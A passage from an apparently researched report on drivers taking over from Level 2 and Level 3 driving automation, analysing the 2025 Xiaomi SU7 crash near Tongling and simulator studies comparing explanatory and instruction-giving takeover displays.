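The drivers may have understood the danger but been too startled to move. Some of the observations fit this explanation, since almost every driver showed surprise and a third of those who crashed never reached for the wheel.

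But the typical driver showed surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object, well before the lead vehicle pulled aside, and that is a long time to remain startled. The low-trust drivers met the same object at the same distance, and all 26 avoided it. In Pipkorn's later study of request timing, nobody crashed in the same scene, including drivers who steered for themselves because they had only adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance. If the scene itself made people freeze, some of those drivers should have frozen too.

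The expectation account is better supported, but it relies partly on what drivers said afterwards, and a person who froze might sincerely remember having waited for the car. Both accounts can also be true of the same driver, who may expect the car to act, realise the mistake with one second left, and then freeze. The published analysis includes no measurements of heart rate or muscle tension, which could help identify such cases.

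### An instinct to rely on the car

These drivers did not trust their own choice over the car's. In Evans and Stanovich's terms, the drivers' intuitive default was to rely on the car and let it continue, and reasoning did not intervene in time.

The drivers had come to rely on the car over half an hour, and most had several seconds between first noticing something and having to act. Time pressure therefore doesn't explain why they expected the car to handle the obstacle, although it did make the mistake harder to correct.

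Kahneman and Klein's conditions for sound intuition help explain why the expectation was misleading. The drivers had received 30 minutes of clear feedback about how well the car followed another vehicle on an otherwise empty road. Their confidence carried over to how the car would handle a stationary object, though they had no comparable experience of that.

The result also casts doubt on the idea that drivers go wrong because nobody has explained the car to them. These drivers had heard before setting off that the car could not deal with objects in its lane, but they did not conclude from this that it would fail to avoid this particular object. An explanation at the moment of danger might have worked better, but the car gave none.

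### What hands on the wheel changed

In the third experiment, 30 drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and another 30 could take them off. A driver who let go got a visual reminder after five seconds and a sound after ten. This was stricter than the European rules of the time, which allowed 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 before an audible one.

The requirement did keep hands on the wheel, and 28 of the 30 drivers already had at least one hand there as the object came near. But they typically began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without the requirement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across both experiments, 30 per cent of drivers with the requirement crashed, as did 26 per cent of those without it. These figures give no sign that the requirement reduces crashes, although the groups are too small to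 rule out a reduction of 15 percentage points in the crash rate.

The reminders also kept drivers' eyes on the road. Without them, some drivers looked away for up to 40 seconds, according to Pipkorn. Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement mainly means understanding the need to act, which neither eyes on the road nor hands on the wheel guarantees.

Drivers can respond much sooner to a sideways drift when their hands are on the wheel. *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better …?* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025) studied a Level 2 system that failed without warning. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for hands-off drivers. Every hands-on driver acted before the car crossed the lane boundary.

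The two results probably differ because the type of failure differed. A driver holding the wheel may feel the steering change as the car begins to drift, and can correct the drift with a small movement. When the car is heading straight for an obstacle, the driver feels no such change. The Swedish result therefore does little to support abolishing hands-on rules, though it is a good reason not to rely on them to prevent collisions with stationary objects.

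Pipkorn suggests making the requirement depend on how engaged the driver is. An inattentive driver would first have to rest their hands on the wheel, then resist the system's steering, and finally do some of the steering. An earlier experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green gives the idea some support. Drivers who ignored visual reminders had to take hold of the wheel, and they coped better when the car later drifted out of its lane. The Swedish experiments never required drivers to do more than touch the wheel, so a stronger requirement might have produced a different result.

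### Seen early, acted on late

Newer simulator work supports the distinction between seeing a hazard and responding to it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), 48 people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, both manually and with Level 2 automation. Pedestrians stepped into the road and oncoming cars turned across the participants' path.

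The drivers first looked at these hazards about equally early in manual and automated driving, but they acted roughly 0.6 to 1 second later with automation. When a pedestrian walked up from the left, for example, manual drivers typically responded 0.6 seconds before the danger materialised, while drivers using automation responded 0.4 seconds after. With the automation on, drivers were also less likely to respond to pedestrians who stopped at the kerb.

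This confirms the pattern but weakens the case that misplaced trust always causes it. Lee and colleagues told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard, and an event occurred about once a minute, so the drivers had little chance to come to expect that the car would handle the hazards. They also had to move their hands to the wheel or a foot to the pedals. The researchers had asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a good reason to wait until a pedestrian stepped out.

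In *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, Downes (2025) reports Macquarie University research in which people using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually, and overestimated both their awareness and their readiness to respond. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Leeds result, because an eye tracker records when a driver looks at a pedestrian, not when the driver recognises a danger.

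If drivers wait because they think the car has detected the hazard, showing them what it has missed might help. *From Awareness to Intent* tested this with 48 drivers and a head-up display that could draw boxes around the objects the car had detected, trace its planned path, or do both. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran straight through it. The boxes improved situation awareness most, while the planned path increased trust most. However, each driver went through six failures, so most of the events tested people who had already watched the car fail. The Swedish drivers had seen the car drive for half an hour without failing, and a display that builds trust could make drivers like them wait even longer.

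## The Xiaomi SU7 crash of March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, eastern China, and caught fire. The three university students inside died. The car had a Level 2 driving system, so the driver had to supervise it throughout. Unlike the test car near Gothenburg, it warned of the obstacle, and the driver took control about a second later.

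Xiaomi, a smartphone maker that launched its first car in 2024, published a summary of the car's data on 1 April. Almost everything the public knows about the last seconds comes from this summary.

### Seventeen minutes of assisted driving

The driver was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), which manages speed, lane changes and slip roads on motorways. The times below come from the English version of Xiaomi's summary in Zhitong Finance's *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the “SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident”*.

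| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA switched on at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Prompt to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver in control; wheel 22 degrees left, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1 degree right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Impact with the barrier |
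| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call triggered |

Roadworks had closed the carriageway, and a diversion led traffic into a lane on the opposite side. Traffic in China keeps to the right, so drivers had to move left to follow the diversion.

Many news reports give the impact speed as 97 km/h. Xiaomi said only that 97 km/h was the last speed its system could confirm before the collision, so the car may have been going somewhat slower when it hit.

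Reporters also disagree about how long the driver had. *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧* (孙 and 张, 2025), in the Qilu Evening News, puts the time from warning to impact at about two seconds. The technology news site TechNode puts it at no more than three, and *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (上观新闻, 2025), from the Shanghai outlet Shangguan, at two to four. Two to four seconds is the natural reading of the log, but the log gives only whole seconds. If Xiaomi dropped the fractions, the true interval could be anything from just over one second to just under five.

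### Room to stop

At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres every second. If the car had held that speed, it would have been 64 metres from the barrier two seconds before impact, 97 metres away at three seconds and 129 metres away at four.

The distance a driver needs to stop is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With one second of reaction and hard braking on a dry road at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 32 + 65 = 97 metres. Reaction takes up a third of that distance.

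| Time from warning to impact | Distance to the barrier | Left after one second of reaction | Result of hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 64 m | 32 m | Hits at 82 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 81 m | 48 m | Hits at 59 km/h |
| 3 s | 97 m | 64 m | Hits at about 10 km/h |
| 4 s | 129 m | 97 m | Stops with 32 m to spare |

(The car was already slowing before the driver took over. This shortens both the distance to the barrier and the distance needed to stop, and the two corrections nearly cancel out.)

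A driver who braked hard a second after the warning could therefore have stopped only if the interval was slightly more than three seconds. With two seconds, even full braking at the instant of the warning would not quite have stopped the car. Xiaomi had advertised a shorter stopping distance for this version of the car, 35.5 metres from 100 km/h, which corresponds to 48 metres from 116 km/h. At that rate, which is a best case, an interval of two and a half seconds would have been just enough.

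One second is also a quick reaction. TechNode cites an NHTSA average of 2.3 seconds for responding to an urgent alert when no outside threat is visible. A driver who took that long would have travelled 74 metres before braking and hit the barrier at about 46 km/h, even with the full four seconds.

Steering round the barrier could have worked in less time. If the car accelerated sideways at 4 metres per second squared, about half of what the tyres could manage on a dry road, it would move two metres, roughly its own width, in one second and complete a full lane change in just under two. If the warning came three seconds before impact, a driver who reacted in one second had time, in theory, to change lanes. If it came two seconds before, the same driver could at best have narrowly cleared the barrier, with the car still moving sideways towards whatever lay on the far side.

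The driver may have come close to clearing the barrier. In KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, an English version of an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, an expert concludes that the car was veering left but had not fully cleared the barrier, which struck the front of the car on the passenger side. An engineer quoted in the article warns that turning so sharply at that speed could easily have made the car skid.

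In the two-second case, braking hard could not have prevented the crash, but it would have reduced the impact speed to 82 km/h, or to 66 km/h with the advertised brakes. In September 2024, the SU7 had received the top rating in a Chinese insurance-industry test that simulated a similar off-centre impact at 64 km/h. We cannot know whether the three would have survived at 66 km/h, but at 97 km/h the car carries more than twice as much energy.

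### Reflex or plan?

Zhu Xichan, a vehicle-safety professor at Tongji University, thinks the driver's response may not have been entirely correct. In *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a Chinese newspaper report, Zhu says the driver turned the wheel sharply but pressed the brake pedal only about 30 per cent of the way, so the car lost little speed. According to KrASIA, hard braking typically requires pressing the pedal about 60 per cent of the way. Zhu says the driver panicked.

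The recorded movements fit that description, since a startled driver might jerk the wheel away from an obstacle, straighten it almost at once and never brake fully. But they fit a deliberate attempt to follow the diversion just as well. The open lane was to the left, and the driver steered left. A driver trying to steer through a gap also has good reason not to brake fully, to save grip for the turn. The driver was pressing the brake harder by the second reading, which may mean that the response was still developing when the car crashed.

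Two readings a second apart are too few to show how the driver turned the wheel. It may have gone much further left between them, or the driver may have turned it smoothly. A continuous trace would show which happened, but even a smooth movement would not prove that the driver had compared options. The driver may have just seen a gap and steered towards it, as the Delft participants perhaps did.

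The speed of the response is no better as evidence. The driver seems to have responded faster than even the most watchful group at Daimler, perhaps because the roadworks' lights or cones were already in view. But the timestamps are only to the whole second, so the delay could also have been nearly two seconds, which would be ordinary.

It is also unclear whether the driver trusted their own choice over the car's. The warning identified an obstacle but did not recommend a manoeuvre. The car was slowing, and the driver continued to slow it while also turning. The driver rejected the car's planned manoeuvre only if NOA would have kept the car in its lane, and Xiaomi has not published what NOA would have done next.

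The earlier alerts are weak evidence about the driver's attention. The distraction alert came 16 minutes before the obstacle warning, and the prompt to hold the wheel came more than seven minutes before it. According to KrASIA, drivers can clear that prompt only by gripping the wheel, but this driver could have let go afterwards. Neither alert shows where the driver was looking at 22:44.

The driver's mother told reporters that her daughter had held a licence since July 2022 and had driven the SU7 alone from Wuhan to Foshan several times, a journey of many hours. KrASIA repeats another outlet's interview in which the mother recalled her daughter calling the technology proven. If these accounts are right, the driver, like the drivers in Sweden, had seen the system cope with ordinary driving but perhaps never with an obstacle of this kind.

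By comparison, a professional tester whom 上观新闻 interviewed after the crash had been able to anticipate a driving system's mistake. The tester was travelling at 90 km/h on an elevated road when a "slow" sign came into view, so damaged that little remained except its flashing red lights. Having tried nearly every driving system on the Chinese market, the tester guessed that the car would mistake the sign for a red traffic light and moved a foot to the accelerator in advance. The car braked hard, and the tester overrode it almost immediately. The decision was fast and intuitive, and it was a good one because it came from long practice with the ways these systems fail.

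### The dispute over responsibility

According to Xiaomi, the system detected the obstacle, gave a warning and began to slow the car, and the driver then took over and continued to brake and steer. The SU7 manual states that drivers must stay in control at all times and are responsible for accidents.

Several experts accept that as a description of Level 2. *小米SU7事故后* (2025), an investigation by the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), quotes Zhang Kangkang, who has a doctorate in automotive engineering from Tsinghua. Zhang says a minimum takeover time is a Level 3 concept, because at Level 2 the driver is always responsible. Zhang thinks a driver who was within the speed limit and took over promptly should have been able to follow the diversion, though two seconds might not have been enough.

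Xiaomi's critics say the warning came so late that no duty to supervise could make up for it. Zhu calls the alarm "not timely enough". The newspaper report that quotes Zhu puts the car 64 metres from the barrier when the alarm sounded. A car travelling at 116 km/h covers that distance in two seconds, so the figure was probably calculated from the shortest interval rather than measured.

The car's sensors make a late warning plausible. The standard SU7 has cameras and a single radar but no lidar, the laser scanner that many rivals use to detect stationary objects at a distance. An industry insider told 36Kr that systems of this kind can detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a motorway, but become much less reliable beyond 60. A driver who needs one second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 60 metres only if the car is travelling at 86 km/h or less. If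 the insider's figure applies to this car, NOA was driving 30 km/h too fast to reliably warn the driver in time to stop.

Automatic emergency braking did not activate either. Xiaomi had advertised that it could respond to a vehicle ahead at up to 135 km/h. After the crash, the company said it does not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals, and TechNode also lists guardrails. Zhang Xiang, who heads the secretariat of an intelligent-transport association, told Southern Metropolis Daily that losing only 19 km/h was clearly inadequate, because a proper emergency stop takes 30 to 40 metres. He was right that the car lost too little speed, but his stopping distance applies to a car travelling at 100 km/h. At 116 km/h, the car would need 48 metres even with its advertised braking performance.

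The marketing may have made drivers expect more. Xiaomi had promoted NOA at a launch event as able to avoid roadworks, according to 南方都市报. The manual listed the obstacles that the collision warning might miss, but one engineer told 36Kr that most drivers do not remember such lists on the road.

Zhu also argues that a car should withdraw NOA from a driver who stays distracted after two alerts. This may be a good rule, but it is unclear whether it would have applied here. The published log contains one distraction alert and, more than eight minutes later, one prompt to hold the wheel, with no indication that the driver ignored either.

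Whether the car was defective is a separate question from the driver's legal duty to supervise it. A lawyer interviewed by 孙 and 张 said that Xiaomi could face product liability if investigators found a fault in the car's design or instructions. The driver's responsibility depends largely on when a person watching the road could have seen the roadworks. If the signs and cones were visible from 300 metres, an attentive driver had about nine seconds to react, and the late warning mattered only because the driver was relying on it. If they were hard to see in the dark, even an attentive driver may have had little more time than the car did.

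### What investigators have and have not published

Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reports that Xiaomi gave its logs to the police on 31 March and that Tongling set up a special investigation team. According to Pandaily's *Three Dead in Xiaomi SU7 High-Speed Collision and Fire Incident*, the city's emergency management bureau classed the crash as a single-party traffic accident, not a production safety incident. This classification means that no other vehicle was involved, but it does not assign a cause.

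In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars of the standard version, the one that crashed, to update their software. The State Administration for Market Regulation's notice, *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (2025), describes the problem as a hazard in Level 2 assisted driving, and *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* (Wu, 2025) mentions defects in recognition. Both sources support the critics' case that the system had a weakness, but they do not establish that the weakness caused the Tongling crash. The crash also led regulators to finalise stricter rules for driver assistance (OECD, *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations*, 2025).

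Investigators have disclosed more about another fatal SU7 crash, in Chengdu in October 2025, than about the one in Tongling. Caixin's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Raises Questions Over Door-Handle Safety* (2026) describes a forensic report that put the Chengdu car's speed at 167 km/h and an official statement that the driver was fully responsible.

The authorities do not appear to have published a cause for the Tongling crash or a ruling on responsibility by early December 2026, and no court judgment has come to light. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, gave another speech on car safety in October 2026. 看看新闻's *雷军再发汽车"安全"宣言* (2026) covers both crashes and Lei's plan for a safety advisory committee, but reports no finding.

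Xiaomi said in April 2025 that it had not been able to examine the wreck, so it could not explain the fire in detail or say whether the doors would open. The distance at which the car first detected the obstacle and how hard NOA was braking when the driver took over also remain unpublished. Zhang Xiang objects that a carmaker in this position can choose which data to release, and other experts want an independent body to hold such records. Footage from the driver-monitoring camera, if it survived, could show whether the driver was already looking at the roadworks when the warning came.

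## Telling the driver why, or telling the driver what to do

The Xiaomi SU7 warned its driver of an obstacle, but no published account suggests that it explained why the roadworks were a problem or pointed to the open lane on the left. Researchers have tested both kinds of message. An explanatory display shows why the driver needs to take over, such as a stopped vehicle ahead or fog too thick for a camera. An action-guiding display shows a manoeuvre that should be safe, such as an arrow into an empty lane.

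If drivers reject the car's plan because they don't know the reasons for it, an explanation should change what they do. If they mainly lack the time to work out which maneuvers are possible, an arrow should help more.

### A robot that is sometimes wrong

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put 30 drivers with an average age of 25 in a simulated Level 3 car. A humanoid robot spoke for the car and asked the driver to take over for events such as fog and roadworks. The robot gave half of the drivers only accurate information, while a third of what it told the other half was false.

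Each driver made two trips. On the first, the robot gave its basic message together with the reason for it ("what" and "why"). On the second, a different robot gave only the basic message, and drivers who wanted the reason had to ask for it.

Drivers given accurate information switched off the automation 1.54 seconds after the request, while drivers given partly false information took 2.45 seconds. Taylor and colleagues think the second group spent the extra time checking the road for confirmation. If so, these drivers were still adjusting to how reliable the car was, which the timed Tsinghua experiment could not test. But the result may not hold when a collision is seconds away, because Taylor and colleagues had used pilot tests to make sure drivers had enough time to react.

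The robot's accuracy seemed to affect compliance only on the second trip, when drivers had to ask for reasons. Taylor and colleagues conclude that explanations kept drivers from noticing how unreliable the robot was. But drivers refused only nine of 240 requests, and the distribution of those refusals can be worked out from the published test statistics.

| | Accurate information | Partly false information |
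|---|---|---|
| Message and reason together | 2 of 60 refused | 3 of 60 refused |
| Reason only on request | 0 of 60 refused | 4 of 60 refused |

Drivers with partly false information refused three requests when they heard the reasons and four when they had to ask, which is hardly any difference. The second row reaches statistical significance partly because refusals in the accurate group fell from two to none. Practice could explain that drop, since everyone made the trips in the same order.

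The experiment also doesn't show how much time an explanation adds to a takeover. Takeover times did not differ between the two robots, but they were measured from the end of the words "please take over", so they exclude the time drivers had already spent listening. Explanations on request are unlikely to be much use in an emergency. Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for one, and some thought asking could be dangerous when time was short.

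### Cars coming out of the fog

The Japanese experts had complained of gaps in their car's display, but nobody tested whether these gaps led to overrides. *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior* (Woide, Colley and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Ulm University that comes close to testing this.

The 28 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a two-lane country road at up to 100 km/h. Fog cut visibility to 50 metres. Four times, the car caught up with a slower vehicle and began to overtake it. Participants could cancel the overtaking by pressing the brake, and the researchers had told them to step in whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe.

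An oncoming car at the same speed would cross those 50 metres in less than a second, so participants could not judge by eye whether it was safe to overtake. The simulated car could, because its radar worked through fog. Participants read about this beforehand and answered a question to confirm they had understood it.

Half of the participants had a bird's-eye map showing the road and any vehicles on it. Half of those with the map and half of those without it met oncoming traffic, which made four groups of seven. Participants with both the map and oncoming traffic rejected 18 per cent of the overtakings, while the other three groups rejected an average of 68 per cent.

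Participants who had both the map and oncoming traffic could see a vehicle on the map and then watch it come out of the fog when they expected it. Those who had the map but no oncoming traffic couldn't check it this way, because the map would show an empty oncoming lane whether or not the radar worked. They could see that the map showed the slow vehicle in front correctly, but this apparently did not persuade them that the car could detect vehicles further away.

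With 28 overtakings in each group, 18 per cent is five rejections, which could all have come from two people. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The eye tracker produced usable data for only eight of the participants with maps, so some may have ignored the map undetected. Still, the difference is large, and it fits the Swedish experiments, in which warning drivers beforehand did not stop them from relying on the car. In both cases, drivers seem to have been influenced more by what they had seen the car do than by what they had been told about it.

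The Ulm result partly supports the third part of the claim, because information about what the car could see reduced overrides. But these participants weren't hurried, and their overrides were hardly irrational, since someone who can see only 50 metres and has no evidence that the car can see further has good reason to brake.

*Tactical-Level Explanation is Not Enough* (2022), a study of automated lane changes, concludes that explaining a manoeuvre at the tactical level is not enough. The tactical level covers single manoeuvres such as overtaking, rather than planning a route or holding the wheel steady. The fog experiment suggests a possible reason. "Changing lanes because the vehicle ahead is slow" explains why the car would change lanes, but gives the driver no evidence that the next lane is empty.

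### Coloured roads and arrows

*Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) tested displays that guide the driver's actions, using 25 people with an average age of 26 in a BMW simulator. The car drove itself at 110 km/h in the right lane of a two-lane highway while participants played Angry Birds on a tablet. The seat vibrated to request a takeover 12 seconds before the car would have hit a slow vehicle.

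A group of faster cars was approaching in the left lane. In half of the events they were about 165 metres behind, which gave the driver about 15 seconds to pull out ahead of them. In the other half they were 50 metres behind and would draw level in 4.5 seconds, so the driver had to slow down and let them pass.

Each participant drove with four displays, which the simulator drew over the view of the road:

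- no picture, only the vibration
- a blue sphere around the slow vehicle
- a green carpet on the left lane if it was free, or a red barrier along the lane marking if it was not
- a green arrow pointing left if the lane was free, or a red arrow pointing backwards as an instruction to brake.

| Display | Waited when the left lane was busy | Pulled out in time when it was free | Braked when it was free |
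|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 77% | 96% | 12% |
| Sphere | 79% | 87% | 33% |
| Carpet or barrier | 85% | 100% | 3% |
| Arrow | 84% | 100% | 7% |

The carpet and the arrow improved choices modestly. Each percentage comes from about 75 takeovers, so the red arrow prevented roughly five of 17 dangerous lane changes. Eriksson and colleagues report no significance test for these rates. The events mostly alternated between a busy lane and a free one, so an observant participant could have guessed which would come next.

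With or without a display, drivers looked at the road after about 1.5 seconds and first moved the wheel after about two. But when the lane was free, the typical driver crossed into it after 5.5 seconds with the carpet or arrow, compared with 7.0 seconds with vibration alone. At 110 km/h, a car travels 44 metres in the time saved. In the takeover model from Daimler, the displays shortened the time spent understanding and choosing (*C*), but not the time spent moving the eyes and hands. Drivers saved the time after they first moved the wheel, so many had probably begun to steer before they decided to change lanes.

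The sphere came closest to explaining the takeover request, because it marked the vehicle that had caused it. It almost tripled unnecessary braking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that drivers did not know what the sphere meant, or took it as a sign of danger. The sphere also drew attention to something drivers would have noticed anyway, and did not help them with the harder task of judging whether the left lane was free.

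The carpet and barrier did give drivers the answer to that question, and they worked as well as the arrow without telling drivers what to do. The choice between "why" and "what to do" therefore seems too simple. A display seems to help if it shows the fact the decision depends on, whether or not it also gives an instruction.

Mental workload was slightly lower with the carpet and arrow (27 points out of 100) than with the other two displays (32). The overall difference was statistically significant, but the difference between any two displays was not.

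Clear instructions reduce bad lane changes but do not eliminate them. With the red arrow showing, people still pulled out in front of the traffic in 16 per cent of cases. Some drivers in the Tetris experiment and in Karakaya's follow-up study also steered into lanes that a display had marked as occupied.

### Sound and vibration from one side

A driver looking at a phone has to look up to see an arrow. Sound and vibration can also indicate a direction, and the driver can notice them without looking up. *A user study of directional tactile and auditory user interfaces* (Gruden, Tomažič and colleagues, 2022) tested these signals with 36 people who played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove along a foggy three-lane motorway at 110 km/h. Half got an alarm from loudspeakers and half got vibration in the seat. Both groups also had a strip of coloured light below the windscreen.

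Six seconds before a roadblock, the car requested a takeover. The cue came from the left if the roadblock covered the left and middle lanes, and from the right if it covered the right and middle lanes, so drivers had to steer away from the cue. A cue from both sides meant that the whole road was blocked and they had to brake.

Participants responded as the cue indicated in 93 per cent of takeovers. They had learned the rule in a practice drive and could see the roadblock as they got closer, so this result doesn't show that people naturally steer away from a sound or a vibration. The researchers didn't test the opposite rule, in which the cue marks the side to steer towards, or a partial roadblock without a directional cue. Some participants might have chosen the correct lane just as often with a plain alarm.

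Gruden and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people respond faster to a warning from the direction of the danger, which favours their rule. They also cite experiments by Petermeijer and colleagues in which vibration worked well as an alarm but conveyed direction poorly. Whatever the best rule is, carmakers would have to agree on it. If a buzz on the left means "danger on the left" in one car and "go left" in another, a driver who changes cars could quickly and confidently steer into the obstacle.

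Drivers reacted about half a second faster to the two-sided cue than to the one-sided cues. Gruden and colleagues suggest that the two-sided cue gave them less to process or seemed more urgent. But the two-sided cue always came with a completely blocked road, so seeing the blockage may have caused the faster reactions. Drivers looked at the road about a quarter of a second sooner after a sound than after a vibration, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance.

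All 18 collisions in the experiment happened at full roadblocks, where a quarter of takeovers ended in a collision. A driver braking at 8 metres per second squared could have waited four seconds and still stopped in time. In four of the collisions, the driver never braked. "Brake" was the simplest of the three instructions, so understanding which side a cue comes from may not be the main difficulty.

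### One emergency, two designs

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 120 km/h is seven seconds, or 233 metres, from a stopped vehicle. The driver can stop in time by braking hard within 4.9 seconds.

Suppose the car gives a spoken reason: "Stopped vehicle ahead. I cannot steer round it. Please take over now." At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking rate, these twelve words take 4.8 seconds, during which the car travels 160 metres. A driver who waits for the message to end, then responds as fast as those with the accurate robot, begins to brake 6.3 seconds after the message starts.

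If a red arrow appears with the alarm instead, the driver needs about a second and a half to look up and see it. In the experiment with the coloured displays, the typical driver pressed the brake 3.0 seconds after a request with the red arrow and 3.6 seconds after one with vibration alone.

| Message | Braking begins | Obstacle seven seconds away | Obstacle five seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reason, heard to the end | 6.3 s | Hits at 99 km/h | Hits at 120 km/h |
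| Alarm alone | 3.6 s | Stops 45 m short | Hits at 67 km/h |
| Alarm and red arrow | 3.0 s | Stops 63 m short | Hits at 29 km/h |

The first row is a worst case, because most people would look up at the first words and could search the road while listening. The other rows use times from drivers who had twelve seconds, and people with less time would probably brake sooner. With seven seconds, the arrow has only a small advantage over a plain alarm because both drivers stop, but with five seconds, the arrow's half-second advantage makes the difference between a moderate collision and a severe one.

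Much of the spoken message's disadvantage comes from its length and the order of its parts. "Brake! Stopped vehicle ahead" gives the instruction in the first half-second, before the driver could have seen an arrow, and the reason can follow while the driver is already acting. A picture can also convey a reason quickly, as the blue sphere did, though not a useful one. Experiments that compare a spoken explanation with a visual instruction change both the medium and the content, so they cannot show which one matters.

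Wang (2024), in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested three kinds of speaking assistant on 39 people in a simulator. The participants preferred more information, but the results indicated that it might slow their response to road hazards.

Gruden and colleagues recommend that the car slow down by itself while the driver takes over the steering. Slowing down would leave more time for any message, including a spoken one.

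### Reasons given in advance

Before an emergency, the driver can take in a long explanation without losing braking distance. The driver can also compare it with what the car does next, as the Ulm participants did with the map. Woide and colleagues recommend leaving such a map on all the time, because drivers can't test a display that appears only at the critical moment.

An experiment by MIT and the robotaxi company Motional illustrates what a driver might learn in advance. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of the work, and *Nature* published the paper in September 2026. The method, CW-Net, explains the decisions of a planner, the neural network that chooses a car's path.

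MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how CW-Net works. The car's planner turns camera and laser-scanner data into an internal summary of the scene, then chooses a path. CW-Net sits between these two steps and translates the summary into concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The last part of the planner has to use those concepts when it chooses the path, so the explanation on the screen contains concepts that contributed to the decision. A separate program that guessed at reasons afterwards could produce a plausible but false explanation.

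On a private track, the car repeatedly stopped when it came near a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist, but CW-Net's explanations showed that it had not. The planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and the car stopped only because a separate emergency braking procedure took over at close range. A driver who knows this can slow down or take control earlier the next time a cyclist appears.

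The safety driver made a mistake similar to that of the Swedish drivers. The Swedish drivers had only a general warning to correct it, whereas CW-Net gave the safety driver specific evidence while the car was driving.

Kenny and colleagues also tested 120 people online and found that explanations helped them predict what a car would do, but neither test involved an emergency takeover. Drivers with a better idea of when the car fails might react sooner in an emergency. To test this, researchers would have to give one group explanations during an ordinary drive and then stage the same sudden failure for everyone.

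*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested boxes drawn around objects, which a driver can easily check by looking for an object without one. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) proposes longer time budgets for complicated surroundings, which would also give the car time for the longer explanations such scenes need. A car that expects to reach its limits in a minute could give the reason right away and save the last seconds for an instruction.

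Drivers also need to know what the car will do once they intervene. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, surveyed people online about who is in charge after a driver performs part of the driving task, and found no dominant answer. In an emergency, a driver might brake thinking the car is still steering, or turn the wheel against the car's steering thinking the car has given up control of it. Neither an arrow nor a spoken reason would correct either mistake in time.

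### When the arrow is wrong

The displays in Eriksson and colleagues' experiment were always right, and the researchers list wrong advice among the things that still need testing. They warn that people may make errors of omission, failing to act because the system gave no prompt, and errors of commission, following a wrong instruction without checking other evidence. They cite a review by Mosier and Skitka in which both experienced and untrained operators made such errors.

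An arrow is meant to save time by sparing drivers from looking in the mirror and judging the gap. But they need to do both to discover that a green arrow is wrong, so errors of commission are likely. About 70 metres after the request, in the scenes with a busy left lane, drivers with the arrow turned their heads less than those with vibration alone. They may have felt no need to check the lane, or the arrow may have held their attention. Either way, they would have been less likely to notice a mistake.

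The experiment's figures give a rough idea of how many mistakes an arrow can make before it does more harm than good. With vibration alone, drivers pulled out in front of traffic in 23 per cent of the scenes with a busy lane. With a correct red arrow they did so in 16 per cent. With a correct green arrow on a free lane, everyone pulled out. If drivers obeyed a false green arrow just as readily, and the car showed one in a share *e* of the scenes with a busy lane, the arrow would stop being useful when

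(1 − *e*) × 16% + *e* × 100% = 23%

This gives *e* of about 8 per cent, so an arrow that wrongly sends drivers into traffic more often than that would be worse than no arrow. If half the drivers noticed the mistake in time, the limit would rise to about 20 per cent. These limits are very approximate because the percentages come from only 25 people, but even infrequent errors can cancel out a modest benefit.

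How often the arrow is wrong will depend on why the car is handing over control. A car that has reached the end of the stretch of motorway where it is allowed to drive itself can still have working sensors, so its advice about changing lanes is probably sound. A car whose radar has failed may be basing the arrow on the same faulty data that caused the takeover request. The arrow looks the same in both cases, so a hurried driver cannot tell them apart.

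A driver with very little time will probably obey an instruction, as the most hurried Tsinghua drivers tended to do in the collision task. A display that sounds an alert only when it predicts a poor choice has the same weakness if the prediction relies on an overestimate of the car's accuracy.

False red signals are usually less dangerous than false green ones. A driver who sees a red barrier beside an empty lane brakes unnecessarily, which could cause a rear-end collision but often just wastes time. A driver who trusts a green carpet over an occupied lane may hit another car at speed. This is a reason to mark where not to go and let the driver choose among the remaining options. The red barrier did this and worked as well as the red arrow. A car that cannot determine whether a lane is free could also leave it unmarked, but drivers used to red barriers might then take the missing barrier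 as a sign that it is.

### Trust ratings and choices

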